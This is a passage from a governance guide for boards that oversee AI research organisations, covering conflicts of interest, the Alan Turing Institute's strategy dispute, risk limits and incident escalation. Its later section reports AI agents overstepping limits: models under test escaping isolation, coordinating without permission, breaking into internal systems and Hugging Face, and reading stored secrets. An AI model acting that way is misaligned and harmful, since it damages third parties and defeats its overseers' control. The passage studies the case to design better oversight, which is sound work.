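Outside assessors can do some of the work of a board's own office. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted four organisations under agreements that include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. But critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the assessors' questions were narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A board's own office would not have to negotiate access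 with management each time.

### Advisory boards without power

Several technology companies have set up ethics boards that look like board committees but can only advise. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google cancelled the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

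Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more serious panel. In 2019 the panel advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

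The Axon panel had influence only while the company was willing to listen. Once it stopped listening, the members could only resign in public. This worked, but they could do it only once. The SSC, by contrast, has the right to halt a release. Anyone invited to join an ethics board should ask which decisions it can block, what documents it can demand, and whether management can cut its budget or dissolve it.

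### A worked example: a charity that tests models

A hypothetical British charity with 25 staff and five unpaid trustees tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It gets 60% of its income from developers whose models it tests, with 30% coming from Developer A, 20% from Developer B and 10% from Developer C. Its trustees are an accountant, a lawyer, a security engineer, a professor of machine learning and a chair who used to run a research institute. The engineer owns shares in Developer A, and Developer B funds two of the professor's doctoral students.

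The first five columns of figures give the trustees' scores from 0 to 3. The last three show how many trustees score at least 2, first with everyone present and then after each recusal.

| Skill | Chair | Accountant | Professor | Engineer | Lawyer | Everyone present | Engineer out (Developer A) | Professor out (Developer B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging model tests | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
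| Information security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Biological risks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Charity law and contracts | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Managing researchers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When everyone is present, the board seems able to judge model tests. But conflicts of interest leave only one trustee who can judge them when the client is A or B, its two largest, and none for a report comparing the two. The board should recruit a biologist and a model tester who has no ties to developers and preferably also knows security.

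The conflict register explains the recusals and adds a problem that they cannot solve.

| Who | Interest | Decisions affected | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Shares in Developer A | Contracts with A and reports on its models | Full recusal; sell the shares within six months |
| Professor | Developer B funds two students | Contracts with B and reports on its models | Full recusal until the funding ends |
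| Lawyer | Sister works in sales at Developer C | Contracts with C | Full recusal from contracts; may discuss test results |
| Chair and accountant | None declared | None | Confirm every year |
| The charity itself | 60% of income from A, B and C | Every report on a client | Disclose in each report; protect payment and publication by contract |

The charity cannot recuse itself from its own reports. If Developer A left, the charity would lose money equal to the cost of seven or eight staff, and its staff know this. Clients should therefore pay in full before testing starts, and the staff who negotiate fees should not write the reports. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are a useful model for publication. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material but not a merely unfavourable finding, and Apollo can explain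 how the cuts affect its conclusions.

The trustees could also try to replace the fees. METR is funded by donations, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that it has not taken payment from frontier developers for evaluations. Its donation page says it also refuses gifts from their employees. Developers still give METR free access to their models, so it depends on their goodwill. The trustees might aim to get no more than 15% of their charity's income from any one client within three years, and meanwhile build a reserve large enough to replace Developer A's fees for a year.

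Suppose the charity publishes eight major reports a year, and two technical trustees should spend five hours checking each one. The yearly hours would be as follows.

| Task | Chair | Professor and engineer, each | Accountant and lawyer, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six three-hour board meetings | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Preparation for meetings | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Committee work | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Training and time with staff | 8 | 8 | 8 |
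| Urgent matters | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Supervising the chief executive | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking test reports | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 112 | 72 |

The five trustees would give a total of 476 hours, about one for every 87 the staff work. They will reach even that total only if both experts can read every report. If three reports concern Developer A and two concern Developer B, only one expert will be able to read each of those five of the eight reports, and the board will be 25 hours short. The new model tester could supply those hours. Until that person arrives, the charity should pay an outside reviewer who has no ties to either developer and who reports to the chair.

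## Setting strategy when funders, founders and scientists disagree

A research charity that depends on a few sources of money can lose control of what it studies as well as what it reports. Its funders and founders may want different things, and its scientists may want to finish projects they have spent years on. The trustees have to settle these disagreements in line with the charity's purposes.

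### Strategy and project choice

To set strategy, the board of a research body makes four decisions. It interprets the purpose in the governing document, chooses a short list of priorities, and decides what to stop, since new work usually needs money and staff from existing work. It also decides how much independence to give up for funding, by setting the conditions it will accept from funders and the largest share of income any one of them may provide.

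A board can reasonably make a field such as weather forecasting a priority, but scientists and managers should choose the individual projects. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) describes Aardvark, a system that replaces every step of forecasting with a single AI model. Trustees who meet up to five times a year could not usefully judge whether to attempt that or to improve one step of the existing process. They can, however, ask who made the judgement, which outside scientists checked it and what result would lead the team to give up.

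The boundary between scientific and strategic decisions is harder to see when managers close many projects at once, because closing every project in a field changes the strategy even though closing any one of them is a scientific decision. The board should therefore approve the criteria for closures and vote separately on leaving any field.

### The Alan Turing Institute narrows its work

*Turing 2.0* (2023), the Alan Turing Institute's strategy, stated its purpose as making "great leaps" in AI and data science research "to change the world for the better". Almost any worthwhile project would fit that purpose. The strategy also named three priorities: defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health.

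An independent panel reviewed the institute that year for its largest funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). According to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the panel praised the research and supported the three priorities, but could not tell which existing activities would end. The founding agreement drew trustees into operational decisions and gave each of them a veto, which had slowed change. The panel found this arrangement hard to justify, since the founding universities no longer provided core funding. It also criticised EPSRC, whose recent one-year grants had prevented the institute from planning ahead.

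The panel made further core funding conditional on a new constitution, a clearer strategy, a financial plan and an implementation plan that listed the activities that would stop. The institute changed its constitution in February 2024. Each founding member can still nominate a trustee, but the board makes the appointment. There must be at least as many independent trustees as members' nominees, and the independent chair has a casting vote. EPSRC then awarded £100 million over five years.

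In the year to March 2025, the institute reviewed more than 100 projects and closed, completed or spun out 78 of them. Many staff had already lost patience with its leaders. In early 2024, after four men got top jobs, more than 180 signed a letter about the lack of women in senior posts. Late that year, 93 staff sent the board a letter of no confidence that covered governance, transparency, diversity, strategic direction and expected redundancies, according to BusinessCloud.

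### The minister's letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, the chair of the Alan Turing Institute. He wanted the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first. He suggested changing its leadership team and made further government investment depend on the institute delivering his vision, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. Yet he also wanted the reforms to reduce the institute's dependence on government money from 2026–27, as Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reported.

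Staff then complained to the Charity Commission. They accused the institute's leaders of misusing public funds and failing to deliver its mission, and warned that the institute could collapse if Kyle withdrew its funding. An earlier anonymous complaint had gone to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC. UKRI passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team, explaining that the institute is an independent legal entity. The institute said an independent investigation of that complaint had found no concerns.

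Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, published their reply to Kyle on 15 August. Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that they agreed to do more on defence and to build closer ties with the defence community "at executive and board level". They said they would continue work on health and the environment where it could support the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Gurr told staff that defence should not be the institute's "sole focus", according to Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*.

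Innes announced her resignation in early September, saying her work on the new strategy was concluding. Kyle left his post in a cabinet reshuffle the same month, but the institute kept to the new direction. In October it announced a mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks. It also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commander, to advise the board on supporting the government's defence ambitions, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025).

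### The Commission's advice and UKRI's review

In March 2026 the Charity Commission gave the trustees formal advice and closed its case. The Commission can issue an official warning when it finds a breach of duty or mismanagement, and it can open a statutory inquiry into more serious concerns. That it gave advice instead suggests it thought the trustees could fix the problems themselves.

UKRI published the results of its own midterm review over the Easter weekend, days after Gurr had left to chair the competition regulator. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* credits the institute with scientific excellence but concludes that its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel made five recommendations:

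- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger governance and a transparent way of setting priorities
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer work with key stakeholders, including seats for them on the board
- a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC.

UKRI appears to have published only a summary, so outsiders cannot see how the panel measured value for money or how it weighed defence against health. If the defence ministry got a seat on the board, the trustee it appointed would still owe loyalty to the charity.

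George Williamson became chief executive in May, with a plan due by September and an independent assessment to follow. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that on 30 November a review found "positive progress" on value for money and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory. This was a better verdict than the one at Easter, but the review did not find value for money satisfactory. It is not yet clear whether the September plan has passed its assessment.

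### Did the board fail to choose?

The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, blamed the institute. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025) reported that it called for a completely new board, with priority for leaders from AI, defence and startups. Good evidence supports part of this view. The 2023 panel could not find out what the institute would stop doing, and in September 2025 the minister Lord Vallance still wanted it to move away from "a broad portfolio of projects", according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). In 2026, UKRI was still asking the institute for a clear purpose.

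But until February 2024 any trustee could block a painful choice, and one-year grants made long-term choices risky. The board had also overseen most of the cuts before Kyle wrote. It mainly failed by acting too slowly, and EPSRC and the founding universities share the blame for that.

The other explanation is that the government pushed a charity off its purpose. Kyle did apply pressure, but English charity law lets a funder attach conditions to its money. The trustees must decide for themselves whether accepting the conditions serves the charity. Under the Charity Commission's guidance on charities and the state, a charity may share the government's aims but must not exist to carry out government policy or instructions.

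The institute's legal purpose is to further education for the public benefit, particularly through research, knowledge exchange and public engagement in data sciences. It mentions neither defence nor health, so the trustees may favour either if the work advances public knowledge. Defence was already one of the three priorities. The trading subsidiary that handles the institute's defence and security partnership brought in £14.4 million of the £49 million total income in 2024–25.

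Secrecy is the more serious legal problem. English charity law treats research as education only if the subject is useful and the knowledge is meant to be shared for the public's benefit. An institute could publish a new method for detecting cyberattacks and keep the details of a particular power station confidential. If everything it learned stayed classified, the work would be hard to describe as education in this sense.

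A charity can carry out non-charitable contracts through a trading subsidiary, whose profits support the charity's purpose. The institute's subsidiary made a surplus of £0.3 million in 2024–25, about 2% of its income. A surplus that small would be a poor reason to take on secret work that did not directly support the charity's purpose.

The law recognises promoting the efficiency of the armed forces as a charitable purpose, but it isn't the institute's purpose. The trustees can adopt UKRI's "single purpose mission" if it means concentrating educational research on security. If it means serving the armed forces as an end in itself, the institute would have to change its articles and get the Commission's consent.

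Refusing Kyle outright would have been risky. In March 2025 the institute had £11.1 million in free reserves, enough to cover about seven months of the £19 million core grant due the next year. Trustees may legitimately consider whether their charity would survive. The danger was less immediate than staff feared, because Kyle also wrote in his letter that the institute should continue to receive the funding needed for its reforms.

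The public reply to Kyle is the best available evidence that the trustees conceded too much. In it, the charity justified keeping health and environmental research by citing the government's missions and funders' interests, when the legal test is whether the work furthers public education. But it also promised to concentrate on research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do, a reason that did not depend on what the government or funders wanted. Minutes showing whether the trustees considered refusing part of Kyle's request would be better evidence than a diplomatic letter to a minister.

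On balance, the institute's slowness in choosing priorities made it easier for the government to choose for it. Kyle's letter helps to explain why defence moved ahead of the other two priorities, but not why the institute cut most of its projects, because the cuts began before the letter. Health has since dropped off the list of research areas in London Tech Week's profile, *The Alan Turing Institute*. None of this proves that the trustees broke the law, but they would find it easier to defend their choices if they had assessed in writing whether each large offer of money fitted the charity's purpose.

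### A purpose test for large grants and contracts

The board could require a written purpose test for any grant or contract worth more than 5% of annual income, and for smaller ones that restrict publication. For an institute with the Turing's income, the threshold would be about £2.5 million. Managers would draft the answers, and the trustees would approve them before anyone signed.

Suppose a defence ministry already provides £14 million of an institute's £49 million income and offers another £5 million a year for software to detect attacks on power stations. The board has capped any one funder's share of income at 30%.

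| Question | Answer | What the board does |
|---|---|---|
| Which words in the charity's purpose does the work further? | Research and knowledge exchange in data science | Continues, provided the institute can publish |
| Who can stop publication, and for how long? | The ministry, indefinitely | Negotiates a right to publish methods within six months, without details of real sites |
| Could a university or company do it as well? | No, because it needs confidential data from several power companies | Records the reason |
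| Would the trustees want the work if a funder with no power over them offered the same money? | Yes, but they would choose a smaller project | Asks for a smaller contract |
| How dependent would the institute become? | The ministry's share of income would rise from 29% to 35% | Refuses the full amount unless other income grows |
| What would stop to make room? | Eight engineers would leave a health project | Compares the two projects before deciding |

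At £1 million a year, the ministry's share would be exactly 30%. The board could accept that amount if the ministry also agreed to publication, and otherwise decline the offer. A small charity could answer the same questions on one page.

### Outside scientific advice

A scientific advisory board is a group of outside researchers who judge the quality and direction of an organisation's science. The institute had a science and innovation advisory group in 2023, but an audit that year found that the institute needed more external strategic advice. Its 2024–25 annual report listed only one advisory group, a Strategic Partners Board. Its strategic partners included Accenture, Roche and the UK's defence and security agencies. If they sat on that board, as its name suggests, they were advising on a portfolio in which they had an interest.

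UKRI's call to reinstate scientific advice suggests that the institute had too little such advice when it made its largest cuts. The trustees did commission an outside review of one programme, on digital society and policy.

Six to eight scientists would be enough for most institutes. The trustees should appoint them, and none should hold a grant from the institute or work for one of its main funders. They should meet the trustees at least once a year without managers present. They would say which work is excellent, which a university could do equally well, and what the institute is missing. A former commander such as Crawford can explain what the armed forces need, but someone else has to judge whether the proposed science would work.

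The scientists should only advise, because they have no special authority to rank defence above health. If the trustees reject the advice, they should give their reasons in writing, and the institute should publish a summary of the advice and the reasons.

### A stop list

Each time the board adopts a priority, it should also approve a list of the work that will stop. The list should give the reason for each closure, the date, the staff and money it frees, the income it loses and anyone who might take the work over. Many projects bring their own grants, so closing them can reduce income as well as spending. The Alan Turing Institute expected lower grant income to offset its savings in the short term.

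The trustees should agree the criteria before they see the names of projects, so that nobody can shape the rules to protect a favourite. Innes wrote that the institute's closures were no reflection on the quality of the work. Recording this for each closed project would help researchers find it another home.

### A recorded answer to staff objections

Staff don't have a vote on strategy, but they often know which projects depend on one person or which partner will leave. When a substantial number of them object in writing, the board should reply within a set time, perhaps 30 days. For each objection, it should say what it accepts, what it rejects and why, and who will act and by when. If staff criticise the chief executive, a trustee should draft the reply. Allegations of misconduct should go to the whistleblowing channel.

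The trustees' report for 2024–25 describes staff surveys and regular updates on employee matters but does not mention the letter of no confidence or any answer to it. Gurr did answer one objection in 2025, with an assurance that defence would not be the sole focus. UKRI has since recommended a single mission with defence at its core, so the new board should tell staff whether that assurance still holds.

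## Building the system that brings risks and incidents to the board

Trustees know they have a problem when 93 people sign a letter to the board, as staff at the Alan Turing Institute did. A warning about an AI model usually starts smaller, perhaps with one team noticing something odd during a test. The directors will hear about it only if someone is required to report it, and staff can't know what to report until the board has decided which risks it will accept.

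### Limits and owners

A risk appetite helps with reporting only if staff can tell when they have exceeded it. "We have a low appetite for loss of control" is too vague for that, whereas an engineer can see when a rule such as "No model under test may connect to the internet without permission" has been broken.

Developers tend to define catastrophes more precisely than their warning signs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law, defines severe harm to include a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But most of its tiers for loss of control are still exploratory. A board that wants to hear of a danger in time to act needs reporting thresholds set far below that level of harm.

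Each limit also needs to be owned by one named executive with the authority to stop the activity that creates the risk. A head of safety who can only advise the research teams is a poor choice to own a research risk. Three entries for a hypothetical developer might look like this.

| Risk | What the board accepts | Limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes from a test | Attempts that the controls block | No connection to the internet without permission | Head of research |
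| Someone steals model weights | Attempted break-ins | No copy outside approved storage | Chief information security officer |
| A released model helps a poisoner | Occasional refusals of harmless chemistry questions | No significant help beyond what public sources offer | Head of product |

A limit of zero means that each breach stops the work and starts a report, though the board may still expect some breaches. The board should promise not to punish anyone for reporting a breach, because otherwise staff will learn to call breaches something else.

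### The three-lines model

The owner of a risk is under pressure to finish the work that creates it, so someone else has to check the controls. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Three Lines Model* (2020) describes the usual division of labour. The first line is the people who do the work and manage its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, security and compliance, who set standards and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

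Jonas Schuett adapted the three lines of defense model for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Researchers and product teams are the first line, and a central risk team belongs in the second. Schuett argued that the model could expose risks that nobody covers and help the board oversee management, though there is little evidence that it works. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, because it blurred responsibility and because risk staff lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue.

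The three lines model is also harder to apply to AI than it looks. A team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities seems to belong in the second line because it checks other people's work, but it is the first line for the risks its own tests create. It may run a powerful model with the normal safeguards switched off, which is itself hazardous, so somebody else should check its test environment.

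Developers also have to decide where second-line staff should sit. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Specialists who work inside research teams see problems earlier than a central team would, but their pay and promotion may come to depend on the manager whose launch they are holding up. A developer could place them with the researchers and let the head of safety decide both.

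### Internal audit's line to the board

Schuett made the case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), arguing that internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also noted that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it achieves little if the auditors cannot recognise bad practices.

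The board can reduce the danger of capture by giving the head of internal audit the same protection that a bank's chief risk officer has, with a board committee deciding appointment, dismissal and pay. The auditor also needs the right to read any log or message without first asking the team concerned.

In one useful and inexpensive audit, the auditors pick 20 safety or security alerts at random each quarter and trace who saw each one, what they decided, whom they told and how long that took. The committee would then see whether warnings reach the people who need to act on them, which it could not learn from the number of alerts alone.

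### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to making the three lines a rule. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its commitment on responsibility for systemic risk, signatories allocate four jobs:

- oversight, which can go to a board committee
- ownership, which goes to executives who run research or products
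- support and monitoring, which goes to an executive who doesn't run them
- assurance, which goes to a head of internal audit or someone similar.

OpenAI is a full signatory. It gives oversight for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its most capable models in the EU. Those directors are legally responsible, but they depend on the parent company to tell them what happens in its research. OpenAI presents material changes in the framework to both the Irish board and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee (SSC). Under the framework's section on incidents, staff notify "appropriate internal teams", but the section mentions neither body. OpenAI could fix this by sending both bodies the same incident report at the same time.

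California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance, but leave the design to them.

| Rule | Status | What it requires inside the developer | Deadline for telling the authorities of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; its safety chapter has applied since August 2025 | The four jobs above, with enough resources to do them | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
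| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Internal governance practices, and an anonymous channel for safety staff whose reports reach directors every quarter | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Internal governance practices | 72 hours |

None of the three sets a deadline for telling the developer's own board about an incident, and all three leave out most near misses. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU Code has no clear category for a model that misbehaves without causing a security breach or measurable harm. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A board that wants to hear about less serious warning signs has to write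 its own reporting rule.

The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, goes further on internal structure. The companies, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might audit against, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, September 2026).

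OpenAI presents its agreements with four outside assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord, and thezvi finds that plausible. But those assessors concentrate on the models, their training and their safeguards. A board also needs someone to check whether an overnight alert reaches a person who can stop the test.

### A channel for staff

Staff need a way to report concerns without going through their managers when a manager is the problem. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, employees can anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Reports about that officer go to members of the board instead. Anthropic promises not to retaliate, and the board receives quarterly updates on noncompliance.

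Quarterly updates work well for reporting patterns, such as one team that keeps skipping the same test. They are too slow for emergencies, so the officer also needs a rule for telling directors immediately about serious reports.

At OpenAI, where a complaint goes has depended more on its type. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), some types of concern went directly to the board's audit committee, while concerns about business or policy decisions, including launches, went to the teams responsible for them. An employee who thought a launch schedule left too little time for safety work could therefore end up complaining to the people who had set it. A newer version of the policy requires managers to escalate issues promptly, and in it the company promises protection from retaliation.

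In September 2026 OpenAI added a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case. OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. If managers overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident, the employee can appeal to senior leadership. This is an improvement, but senior leaders may themselves want to keep the incident quiet. OpenAI could add a final appeal to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) with almost no effort.

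According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about an incident in which OpenAI's agents targeted a wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this doesn't address the allegation about executives.

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside organisations. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denies retaliation. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, says managers gave him no written reasons.

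Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI wrote to its Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, warning that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Even a justified dismissal can silence other people if they cannot tell why it happened. A board could require management to consult its safety committee before dismissing anyone who has raised a safety concern or worked with outside investigators in the past year. If security required immediate removal, management could suspend the person and consult the committee the next day.

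### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment, worked together without permission and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees warn that OpenAI is not monitoring tests properly | Top executives |
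| Around 26 May | A team sees an agent communicating with others, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to a test; on-call staff advise that it can continue | The responders and on-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that models have compromised an internal service | The leaders of the security response, who don't grasp that the models have been working together |
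| 7 July | Security tests resume | The staff running them |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | Security responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Executives, who get regular reports during the response |
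| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported much of this a month before the technical report. Its sources said that OpenAI did not detect the attack until after Hugging Face disclosed it, and that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI contacted it about the models. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them when Reuters asked. OpenAI's report later confirmed the main dates. The clearest difference is the date of the companies' first contact, which Reuters put at about 20 July and OpenAI puts at 17 July because it counts its customer enquiry.

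METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the main outside investigation and published 91 pages. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period starts on the day the tests resumed and ends before anyone at OpenAI connected the models to the attack. The investigation therefore can't be used to judge whether staff handled the warnings in May and June reasonably, and the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

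OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weak escalation contributed to the incident and that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. The people who decided what to do in July were not those who had seen the models communicating in May.

Better escalation to executives would not have solved everything, because the two employees did email them a warning. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The employees said no new safeguards followed. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously. If the employees are right, the missing step was escalation from the executives to the board.

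### When the safety committee found out

It is not publicly known when the SSC first heard about any of this. The earliest dated evidence is from 24 July, when Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the committee was overseeing the review. So the committee was involved within three days of the public disclosure, and it may have known sooner.

OpenAI's technical report describes the committee's general role but gives no date on which anyone informed it. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain how it had kept the committee informed as earlier incidents came to light. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported that Senator Josh Hawley had also opened an inquiry and requested records on how OpenAI handled rogue AI activity.

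Who deserves the blame depends on when the committee heard. If it heard in May or June and let the tests continue, its members misjudged the danger or didn't press hard enough. If nobody told them until late July, the committee had the power to halt a release but no reliable way of learning that it might need to use that power.

OpenAI has since promised triggers based on severity, clearer ownership and named people who can stop a test or approve a restart. Its published outline of the new protocol doesn't include a rule for telling the board. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's safety decisions at each stage "may be" reviewed by an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC. An escalation rule should use "must" and set a deadline in hours.

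### A worked escalation table

The table below is for a hypothetical frontier developer whose board has a safety committee. The clock starts when any employee sees the event, even if nobody understands it yet. Otherwise the clock would never start for a confusing event, which may be the most important kind.

| Level and trigger | First action | Who must hear, and within how many hours |
|---|---|---|
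| 1. A model tries to get round a control and fails | Record it in a log that all safety and security staff can read | Risk owner: 24. The committee gets a monthly summary |
| 2. A model under test reaches the internet or contacts other agents without permission | Pause the test within 30 minutes | Risk owner and head of safety: 2. Committee chair: 24 |
| 3. A model compromises a company system, or a second level 2 event occurs within 60 days | Stop all similar tests; the head of safety must approve a restart, and the committee chair has 24 hours to object | Chief executive: 2. Committee chair and head of internal audit: 6. Whole committee: 24 |
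| 4. A model may have entered someone else's systems, or model weights may have left the company | Stop everything related and preserve the records | Chief executive and committee chair: 1. The affected organisation: 12. Whole board, and any nonprofit or trust above it: 24 |
| Staff route. An employee believes that managers are ignoring a safety warning | The employee contacts the committee's own lawyer | Committee chair: 24 |

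The 30-minute pause follows a rule OpenAI adopted after the incident. When its monitoring produces one of the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. People can work that fast, as they did in a separate incident in September, when monitoring flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

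If the reporting routes in the table had been in place before the events of the summer at OpenAI, the two employees who warned about monitoring could have used the staff route. The committee chair would have heard their warning within a day, months before the attack.

The event the team saw in late May is level 2. If they saw it on 26 May, the chair would have known by 27 May, 45 days before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The alert on 27 June led responders to a second event, which is level 3 because it was of the same kind and came 32 days after the first. The on-call staff would have had no authority to let the test continue, and the whole committee would have known by 28 June.

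The compromise that responders found on 5 July would count as level 3 by itself. OpenAI restarted its security tests two days later. The rules in the table would still have allowed this, but the head of safety would have had to approve the restart and the committee chair could have objected. By then the chair would have received three notices in six weeks and had good reason to ask whether they were connected.

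On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. A 30-minute limit would have required a pause by 12:33. At about 14:43 the models read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, which an effective pause would have prevented. OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face on the same day, 20 July, so the table would have changed little there.

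It would have made more difference in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics portal in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The table allows 12 hours, and OpenAI has conceded that it should have been much faster.

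This exercise has the benefit of hindsight and doesn't reveal some of the table's weaknesses. The table would not have helped between 11 and 16 July, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack. The company's monitors of models' reasoning were not running on those tests. Business Today reports that when OpenAI later replayed the events with its new monitoring, an alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. But OpenAI had studied this escape closely by then, and a new kind could be harder to spot. A pause also depends on a working stop mechanism. David Robinson, who used to lead OpenAI's work on safety transparency, has pointed to a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

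Too many notices would also be a problem. If each level 2 event takes the chair 20 minutes, ten a month would take a little over three hours, which a part-time director can manage. Two hundred would take about 67 hours, and the chair would stop reading the notices. The committee should review the numbers every quarter. If they are too high, the committee's own staff could sort the notices first. Management shouldn't be allowed to raise the threshold by itself, since a large number of level 2 events may mean that the tests are unsafe.

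A 25-person charity that tests models for developers can fit its reporting rules on half a page. Staff phone the chair within 24 hours if a model escapes its test environment, if a client's confidential material leaks, or if the chief executive tells them to change a finding. They also need a second trustee's number in case the chair doesn't answer.

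## Deciding whether to release, delay or stop a model

A committee chair may hear of a dangerous test result within a day and still be unable to act on it. The chair's power to act depends on the board's decision rights, which differ greatly between AI developers.

### Four levels of decision right

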